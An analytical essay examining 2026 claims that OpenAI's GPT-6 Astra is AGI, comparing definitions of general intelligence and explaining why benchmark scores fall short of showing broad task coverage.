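# Whether general intelligence requires broad task coverage beyond narrow benchmarks

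## The argument from test scores to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with general rather than specialised ability. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a system with general ability could learn chess, draft a contract and plan an experiment. Definitions differ beyond that rough idea. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term was used in the 1990s by a small community of researchers who still hoped to build thinking machines, a hope most people then considered crackpot. The term has since spread beyond technical papers and influenced trillions of dollars of investment.

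OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X. OpenAI had used Nvidia's chips to train Astra.

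Huang had said much the same in March, but then he was responding to a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, a test that Fortune (2026) described as unusual. In September Huang offered no test. He also had a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That interest is a reason to look for other evidence, though not a reason to think he is wrong.

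It is less clear whether Brockman had a definition in mind. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found no definition, test or threshold of evidence in Huang's statement or Brockman's. The Next Web credits Brockman with OpenAI's definition, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes different wording from the company's Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's quoted remarks contain neither version. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. Within hours of Huang's post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of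 such claims, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's reply but argues that Huang was right.

Brockman did give some grounds. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist reported in *Yeni modeli Astra’yı duyurdu* that he pointed to models that solve hundred-year-old mathematical problems and can also speed up the economy and help people in their private lives. He added that Astra can do anything a person can do with a computer. This is a claim about task coverage, the range of tasks on which a system has demonstrably worked, and it goes well beyond any score that OpenAI published.

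### Models, tests and the software in between

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word of a passage. Given "the capital of France is", it assigns most of the probability to "Paris". To predict well across all kinds of text, a model has to learn grammar and a lot about the world. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-4, in 2023. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 could answer almost any question sensibly and that it scored a 5, the top mark, on an American Advanced Placement biology exam.

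Researchers compare such systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld 2.0, for instance, tests how well systems operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on it at about 40 minutes a task, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes, according to Business Standard. A benchmark is narrow when all its tasks are of one kind. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains only very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

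An agent is a model that acts, sees the result and acts again in a loop. In OpenAI's launch video, Astra booked a tennis court. A chatbot could have explained how to book one, but an agent has to find the booking page, choose a time, check the updated page and continue from there. An early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move and 99.9 per cent with one that kept it. A score therefore belongs to a model together with its harness, even when the headline names only the model.

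A robot model produces movements where a language model produces words. Google's RT-1, from 2022, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as to pick up a can from a counter, and outputs commands for the robot's arm and wheels. Models that map images and an instruction to movements are now called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

### An earlier version of the argument

People were inferring AGI from scores well before Astra. In early 2023, several employees of an AI safety company argued on a web forum that there was a significant probability of AGI within five years. Brockman and Huang were celebrating, while these employees were alarmed, but they all read the evidence in a similar way. The employees listed recent successes: Agent57, which plays Atari games; Whisper, which transcribes speech; Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from descriptions; and a handful of robots.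 They added that AI was already superhuman at almost any task for which someone had defined a benchmark. They could think of no remaining obstacle that would last more than six months once a laboratory put serious effort into it.

Some readers thought the six-month figure was plainly wrong. One pointed out that DeepMind had needed at least a year and a half to bring AlphaGo to professional standard at the board game Go, and OpenAI at least two and a half years for a program that played the video game Dota 2. Both were large, well-funded teams working on games with fixed rules.

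The livelier dispute was about robots. One reader accepted most of the case but objected that machines were near human level in writing and nowhere near it in motor control. This reader thought the gap hardly mattered, since the danger from AGI would come from reasoning and planning. Another thought it might matter a lot. This second reader argued that robots must be reliable because unreliable ones destroy hardware, and that the lack of reliable robots could mean researchers had yet to learn something basic about AI in general.

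A third reader argued from biology that people misjudge which tasks are hard. We are aware of the steps we take when we play chess but almost wholly unaware of those we take to keep our balance, so we overrate the difficulty of chess and underrate that of balance. An opponent answered from control engineering that machines already balance a double pendulum and keep a damaged quadcopter in the air, tasks for which human reactions are too slow. In the opponent's view, robots had been held back by scarce, expensive hardware and by a demand for accuracy that nobody makes of a chatbot. The third reader then set the challenge of building one robot that could, at the level of a nine-year-old child, play football on a rough field, dance a tango in a crowded room and clean a building it had never entered. The opponent replied that machines were superhuman at each of these tasks, and that no machine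 was superhuman at the full set only because nobody had tried to build one.

The reply concedes more than its writer seems to have noticed, because "general" refers to the full set of tasks combined. If separate machines each excel at one task, it may follow that a single machine could do them all, but that step needs an argument. "Nobody has tried" only means that evidence is lacking. The original list has the same weakness, since Agent57 cannot transcribe speech and Whisper cannot play Atari games. Only one item on it, DeepMind's Gato, was a single network that played games, captioned images and steered a robot arm.

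The gap reappeared in 2026 in a subtler form. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society observes, a different and more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it, so Astra should not be credited with finding it. A laboratory's best results taken together may cover a wider range of tasks than any single system it has built can perform.

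### Two questions about breadth

These disputes tend to confuse whether breadth is part of what general intelligence means with whether someone must test breadth before anyone may infer it. Both questions are separate from how well a system performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out, while the first large language models were barely articulate yet general.

One can consistently answer yes to the question about meaning and no to the question about evidence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, comes close to doing so. He stresses that the G in AGI stands for "general" and complains that people now confuse generality with superhuman intelligence or consciousness. But he ascribes generality to systems without first surveying their performance across tasks. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig claimed that AGI had already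 arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He explains this by calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a wider capacity and can be asked to do an open-ended set of things.

Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in people, and that patients who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are built differently, with no clear separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. Even if he is right, such a system could still be poor at tasks that depend on neither language nor reasoning.

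His position is at least a reasonable kind of position. A thermometer maker checks the instrument at a few temperatures and trusts the readings in between, because the maker knows how the liquid expands. If the maker understood this less well, more of the range would need checking, and readings far outside the tested points would deserve little trust. Similarly, how many kinds of task we must test before inferring performance on the rest depends on how well we understand why these systems succeed. The claim that language brings the other abilities with it is one explanation of their success, but it too needs support from tasks outside language.

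### Five premises

Anyone who concludes from benchmark scores that a system is generally intelligent, without testing it on every kind of task, must rely on an argument like the following.

1. The score measures an ability and not a quirk of the test.
2. That ability carries over to tasks on which nobody has tested the system.
3. A system that succeeds at single tasks can join them into long work.
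4. The ability extends to physical tasks, or else physical tasks do not matter to general intelligence.
5. The tasks needed to build further AI fall within the range that the scores have shown.

The premise about quirks concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a system has met the answers during training, a perfect score in mathematics is evidence of its memory rather than its mathematical ability. The premise that ability carries over concerns transfer, which is success on tasks, objects or settings that differ from those in training. The first premise can hold when the second fails, since a system could be excellent at mathematics and hopeless at running a shop.

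Brockman is optimistic about transfer because of the interface. In the Stratechery interview, he said that OpenAI's vision since its founding in 2015 was that an AI trained to take in the pixels of a screen and use a keyboard and mouse could address any sort of task. Until recently, engineers had to write a special connector for each program a model used, and software without a suitable interface was out of reach. An agent that works the screen directly needs no connector. This is a good reason to expect agents to have access to more programs, but it doesn't show that they can use them all competently. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, agents still miss more than a quarter of the available score.

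Astra's published scores are lower for long tasks than for mathematics. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. The size of the gap means little because the two tests differ in difficulty and in how they award marks. Still, the scores show that the same model can, in the same month, be nearly perfect on one benchmark and middling on another.

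People accept the premise about physical tasks for different reasons. One engineer in the 2023 dispute believed that robot control was nearly solved, while the reader who first complained about the robots believed that it was far from solved but irrelevant. Another reader doubted that physical and intellectual ability could be separated so neatly, since a system with no motor skill might also lack the spatial sense needed to design a physical object. Much also depends on the definition of general intelligence. Brockman's claim about what a person can do with a computer excludes physical work altogether, while "most economically valuable work" excludes it only if enough of the value lies elsewhere.

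The premise about building AI matters because it offers a way around the others, even though most generally intelligent people could not build an AI system. If a system can do the research and engineering that produces better systems, a successor could fill the gaps in its coverage. In 2023, another reader sketched how this might work. Engineers would assemble a large collection of tasks involving sight, sound, text and a robot body, and have a learning program search for designs that scored well across the collection. Later they would add the task of designing a better system. The reader also listed drawbacks, including the large amounts of human labour needed to build the tasks and computing power needed to train each candidate.

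The strength of the argument depends partly on whether its five premises are independent. If they are, and each has an 80 per cent probability, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so a person who finds every premise likely should still find the conclusion unlikely. The premises are probably not independent, though. If a single general ability lies behind the scores, evidence for one premise supports the rest, and the combined probability is higher. If each score reflects a separate skill, a system can satisfy one premise and fail the next. The dispute over whether intelligence is one thing or many therefore affects how much we can infer from a mathematics score about other abilities.

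If the premise is false, the scores fail to establish that Astra has general intelligence, though it may still have it. The remedy would be to test Astra on the missing kinds of work. The AGI Society notes that several of the dimensions researchers have proposed remain untested on Astra. Earlier in the year, in the interview Kantrowitz published in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman had said that OpenAI was moving on from benchmarks because developing the technology further required seeing how people used it in real work. He described benchmarks as almost cerebral demonstrations of capability.

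## What different definitions of general intelligence ask for

Testing Astra on the missing kinds of work requires deciding which kinds are missing, and that depends on how general intelligence is defined. The term's origin does little to settle the definition. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces it to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 article on military automation and the risks of technology. A few years later, some AI researchers who had never heard of Gubrud were choosing a book title. They rejected *Real Artificial Intelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed *Artificial General Intelligence*, partly because the abbreviation was easy to say.

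The group wanted to revive an older ambition. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Two of these five tasks need a body. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told the magazine that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. Brockman's claim about Astra fits the last and narrowest of these definitions.

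Researchers define general intelligence in four main ways: by the reward an agent can earn across many environments, how efficiently it learns, how closely its abilities match a person's, and the work it can do.

### Reward across environments

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned the sentence into a formula:

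Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so it is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones. Σ means adding up the results, and Υ is the agent's intelligence.

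The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment, and every extra bit of complexity halves that weight. For example, an agent might have two buttons to choose from. In one environment, the left button always gives a reward. In another, the rewarded button changes in an intricate sequence that the agent has to work out. If the shortest programs for these environments are 3 bits and 10 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so the easy environment counts 128 times as much as the hard one. Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length affects this ratio.

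An agent that always presses left collects the full reward in the easy game and nothing in the hard one, so it scores 0.125. A second agent solves the hard game perfectly but sometimes makes mistakes in the easy one, where it collects 0.9 of the reward. It scores 0.9/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.113. The formula ranks the second agent lower, although most people would probably call it the more intelligent of the two.

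The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two environments. Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, so an agent that could only press left would fail in almost all of E, and the weights of those environments would add up to a large loss. Some weighting like this is also necessary, because an unweighted sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite. But the choice of weighting matters. The definition includes any physical task that a program could simulate, but a particular kitchen takes a great many bits to describe, so it gets very little weight. An agent could do very badly in that kitchen and still score almost as high on this measure.

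Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. The length of that program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter conceded that they had practical problems to solve before anyone could build a test on their definition. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later proposed such a test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. It generates interactive environments by a set procedure and measures how well an agent adapts to them, with allowances for agents that work at different speeds.

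### Efficiency of learning

An agent could do well on Legg and Hutter's formula because its designers had stored good moves for millions of games. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, thought such an agent would show its designers' intelligence rather than its own. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His measure rises with the skill the system reaches and with how far the new tasks differ from those it has met. It falls with the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with) and with how much experience it needs.

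Suppose three players reach the same standard at a new card game. Anna needs 20 hands, while one program needs a million. A second program also needs 20, but its designer had already built in the best opening strategies. All three would score the same on a test of skill. Anna ranks highest by Chollet's measure, because the first program needed far more experience and the second started with more knowledge of the game.

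On this account, breadth is the range of tasks a system can learn, which may be much wider than the range it can already do. The definition doesn't specify which tasks count, so an evaluator can include carpentry or leave it out, and the result applies only to the tasks the evaluator chose.

Experience is easier to measure than priors. ARC-AGI-3 scores the number of actions a system takes, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats as a measure of how much experience of the game the system needed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level, on average, than human solvers. But Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text and code before its first move. The human players also had decades of life behind them, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but nobody has a common scale for Astra's training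 and the players' life experience.

Another limit, according to Huxiu, is that Astra invents its own notation to keep track of an unfamiliar environment, which is impressive, but discards it before the next task. Such a system may learn each game quickly and still learn inefficiently over a hundred games, since a person would carry over some of what they learned from earlier games.

### A human-like profile

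*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of mental test results. The list has ten components, each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

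| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

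Among the definition's components, on-the-spot reasoning means solving problems that learned routines can't solve. Memory storage means taking in new information and keeping it, such as the gist of a story or a correction that a user made last week. Memory retrieval includes recalling facts without inventing any. The definition leaves out motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". It also leaves out economic value, so a system with a full score would have the abilities of an educated person but might not be able to replace one at work.

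GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning accounts for 7 of those points, and mathematics and hearing for 6 each. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed nothing. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals for only these two models, so there is no later score to check for changes in the memory components.

A single total can hide a gap like this. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten components, while another scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on memory storage. Both total 90 per cent, so someone who saw only the totals would have no reason to prefer either. The second system could draft an excellent contract, but it would have to be told the client's name again every morning.

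A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would expose the gap because a zero anywhere makes the whole result zero. That seems too harsh, though. Some people with brain injuries cannot form new lasting memories but can still reason, hold a conversation and play chess, and few of us would say that they have no general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the worst of the problem by publishing all ten scores and by reserving the name AGI for 100 per cent, which no system can reach with a component missing. Readers could still mistake a score of 57 or 90 per cent for the fraction of the work completed, when the last tenth might be the hardest.

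### Paid work and lists of tasks

Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, based his test on employment rather than mental abilities. In 2005 he proposed that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. His test includes physical work, such as laying bricks and washing the elderly.

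The definition in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", comes from the same idea and is harder to apply. Business Standard divides it into breadth across kinds of work and autonomy in doing it, and judges that Astra advances mainly on autonomy. But "most" could refer to hours, wages or kinds of job. The result also depends heavily on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. A system might outperform people at 60 per cent of the tasks in every occupation and still be unable to do any whole job, if the remaining 40 per cent always included something essential.

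Informed people have disagreed about whether the same model meets the charter's definition. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. OpenAI now has less need to settle the matter, because its contract with Microsoft uses fixed dates for certain terms that once depended on AGI. Huxiu reports that when a reporter at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he said the word no longer affected the agreement and had become more of a mission.

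In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with six levels of performance: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They classified systems separately as narrow or general. They rated ChatGPT as general but only emerging, a rating that requires a system to match or somewhat outperform an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. As Scientific American points out, they don't specify which tasks, or how many, a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow.

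A list of tasks supplies what the levels leave out. The shortest list has one item, the coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. This one task requires several abilities because each home is different. The machine needs a body, and it has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen, search for the filters and cope when there are none. But a robot company could spend years working only on coffee, and its machine might then pass the test without being able to make toast.

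Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up a longer list for a bet at the end of 2024. It has ten tasks, none of which requires a body, and the two men agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the G in AGI. Some are things ordinary people do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others involve writing legal briefs without invented cases and long computer programs without bugs. Three require producing a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

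Forrester objects that several of these describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The pass mark supports this objection, because only seven of the tasks don't involve winning a prize. To pass eight, a system would have to succeed at one of the three that do, which hardly any human could. The list may still work as strong evidence of generality, because a system that passed eight such different tasks would be very hard to call narrow. But it would be a poor minimum requirement, since a system could fall well short of it and still have all the breadth of an ordinary educated adult.

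Another drawback of any published list is that developers can prepare for it. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" to address this, in which the judge designs the tasks and reveals none in advance. This would make preparation harder, but two judges with different tastes might reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist, because the G stands for general.

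### Two forecasting questions

Forecasters need criteria that somebody can check, so the forecasting platform Metaculus runs two questions with detailed lists. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the less demanding one. A single system has to meet four criteria:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
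- score at least 90 per cent on sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having met fewer than ten such exams in training;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all its rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The other question concerns the first "general" AI system, rather than the first "weakly general" one. Its criteria appear in a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio and try hard to identify it as a machine. It must answer questions in many academic subjects with a mean accuracy of 90 per cent and at least 75 per cent in each subject, and solve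 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent. A collection of specialised subsystems doesn't qualify; for example, the system that builds the car must also be able to report on its progress and name the parts.

The latest median forecasts are 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one, about three years and two months apart. The second list includes a robot and the first doesn't, but the gap may not be how much longer forecasters expect robots to take.

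The questions differ in too many other ways for that. The second has a longer and more hostile Turing test, plus a knowledge exam and a programming test that the first lacks. Even if the exam and the programming test are already within reach, the Turing test and the model car could still explain the later date. The first question also has requirements of its own. A system could build the car and pass every exam, yet fail the "weak" question because nobody had trained it to play Montezuma's Revenge, or because its training data included too many old SAT papers. Forecasters have pointed out that today's largest models have very probably been trained on more than ten, and that their developers are unlikely to publish the details. They have also noticed that a judge can unmask most commercial chatbots by asking for something the terms of service forbid. Such obstacles push the first date later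 for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, which makes the gap between the dates look smaller.

In October 2025, the median forecast was 17 October 2027 for weak generality and June 2033 for the general system. The first date has barely changed since then, while the second has moved more than two and a half years earlier. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robotics or, equally, about AI's ability to handle long adversarial conversations. To isolate the effect of robotics, Metaculus would have to ask the same people the second question without the car task.

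### Astra under each definition

The AGI Society checked one system, Astra, against many proposed tests. Evaluators had tried Astra on reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, all of which take place at a computer. The evidence for the older tests is often second-hand. In the Society's table, the entries for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, cite results from earlier GPT models and none from Astra.

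| Definition or test | Physical tasks | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Included if a program can simulate them | Nobody can calculate the score |
| Chollet | Depends on the chosen range | Learns unfamiliar puzzle games in few actions; no measure of its priors |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Excluded | No published score |
| OpenAI's charter | Included in principle | 59.3% on realistic office tasks, 41.4% on automating workflows |
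| DeepMind's levels | Excluded | Plausibly above "emerging", but there is no agreed set of tasks |
| Nilsson's employment test | Included | Results only for work at a computer |
| Coffee test | Required | None in the fields that the AGI Society lists |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Excluded | One or two of ten, by Marcus's estimate |
| Metaculus, general system | One assembly task | Question still open |

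The estimate for the ten tasks comes from Marcus, an interested party. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing, when Astra appeared, that no AI had succeeded at any of them as far as he knew. Three days later he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The quick revision suggests that he was guessing. One of the tasks is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and Astra did this for the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Converting one proof falls far short of handling arbitrary proofs, but it shows why the count is uncertain.

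The office results are also hard to judge against the charter, which requires a comparison with human workers across the economy. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, the test of realistic office tasks. That score is a percentage of marks on a fixed exam and doesn't compare Astra with people, so it doesn't mean that Astra outperforms them at 59.3 per cent of office work. The exam also doesn't cover the whole economy.

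Someone who accepts all of this evidence can therefore call Astra AGI or refuse to, depending on the definition they use. On DeepMind's scale, ChatGPT already reached the lowest grade of AGI, but Nilsson's test includes a large part of the job market that Astra hasn't begun on. Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself proves that AGI has not arrived, since a system that had really crossed the threshold would end the argument. But much of the argument is about where the threshold is, and people can agree on what a system does and still disagree about that.

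### The exchange in *Nature*

The philosophers and scientists Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* early in 2026, months before Astra, that current language models already qualify as AGI. They count success in the Turing test as part of the evidence. There are good arguments for this position. No person can do everything, so it would be odd to require it of a machine. We normally credit strangers with general intelligence after a conversation and a few pieces of work, without testing them on ten components. And a system that can discuss medieval law, repair a program and write a passable sonnet no longer seems narrow.

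Marcus replied in the same journal with Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies how information spreads online, and the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro. In the longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years until commercial incentives encouraged people to weaken it.

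Mitchell's history gives them some support, since it shows that definitions narrowed towards what machines could do. But the narrowing began when robots fell short of expectations, well before anyone was selling chatbots, which complicates their account. If the original meaning is binding, physical tasks should be restored too, yet Marcus's ten tasks include none.

They mainly argue that strong test performance, even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They accept that a generally intelligent system would probably do well on benchmarks. But developers can train a system on material that closely resembles a test, and a chatbot can fool inexpert judges with conversational tricks, as one called Eugene Goostman reportedly did in a Turing test. They cite medical research in which models kept giving correct answers after the researchers removed essential information,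 then became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that can answer without that information is presumably relying on something other than medical reasoning.

Their appeal to economics is the weakest part of the reply. They cite automation studies from 2023, which found that the best systems could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The 2023 studies concern much older models, and productivity depends on how fast firms reorganise as well as on what AI can do, so even a very capable system could add little to output.

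The deeper disagreement is over whether behaviour can ever show that a system has general intelligence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say we shouldn't credit the pigeons with abstract thought, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. They describe a similar result from a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same final ratings, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement. The models gave confident ratings even when the material included warnings that it was uncertain.

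Both examples seem to me to support a more modest conclusion than the one they draw.

These cases show that a test which records only final answers can miss an important difference that a wider test would reveal. The pigeons fail when asked to do anything else with the concept of a person, and the models lose points when their news ratings are marked for confidence as well as accuracy. These results are a reason to demand broader and better tests, but they don't show that successful behaviour could never be enough. Anyone who believes this should explain what else would count. Chen and colleagues, conversely, should say how much failure outside the tests would overturn their verdict.

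### Giving up on generality

Some researchers think both sides are arguing about something that doesn't exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities can work against one another. For example, young children's rapidly changing minds make them fast, flexible learners but bad at long-term planning.

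In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make the fullest case for dropping the idea of general intelligence. They argue that people reason in a circle when they define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. They say evolution fitted us for a limited set of tasks, and we feel general because we cannot perceive what we are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Any decent chess program beats him, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

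Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that it would hardly matter if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

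They also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and find that each of the popular ones fails at least one of these requirements. Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. This objection rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats all others on every problem. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general. OpenAI's is impossible to assess because the list of valuable work keeps growing.

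Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Legg and Hutter offer a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The no free lunch theorem weights every possible problem equally, whereas their formula deliberately gives simpler problems more weight. The chess example is about how well Carlsen plays, not how many different things he can do, and DeepMind's levels rightly rate performance and generality separately. Goldfeder and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over more tasks has less for each. But this assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next. If it helps a lot, a broad system may also outperform specialists at their own tasks.

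Superhuman adaptable intelligence, proposed as a replacement for AGI, is the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and to fill gaps where we have no ability at all. It would be measured by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This has an advantage over a fixed list, because a system that learns fast can meet demands that no one foresaw. The definition also includes physical skills such as locomotion. Yet "anything important" covers more than the ten components of Hendrycks and colleagues, and somebody still has to decide what is important and choose the tasks used to measure how fast a system learns. A laboratory pursuing this goal would need evidence from at least as many kinds of task as one pursuing AGI.

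## What a benchmark score does and does not show

Whichever tasks a definition of general intelligence includes, most of the evidence that a system can do them will be test scores. A score only counts marks, so using it to support a claim about ability means assuming that the questions and marking are sound, that the system hadn't already seen the answers, that the test harness gave it a fair chance, and that the questions represent the wider range of tasks the claim is about. Each of these four assumptions has failed on at least one well-known benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users don't really care how a system performs on a particular mathematics benchmark, but whether it can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes or price their insurance.

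### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of whether AI can do software engineering. It has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem is based on a fault that somebody reported and a programmer fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

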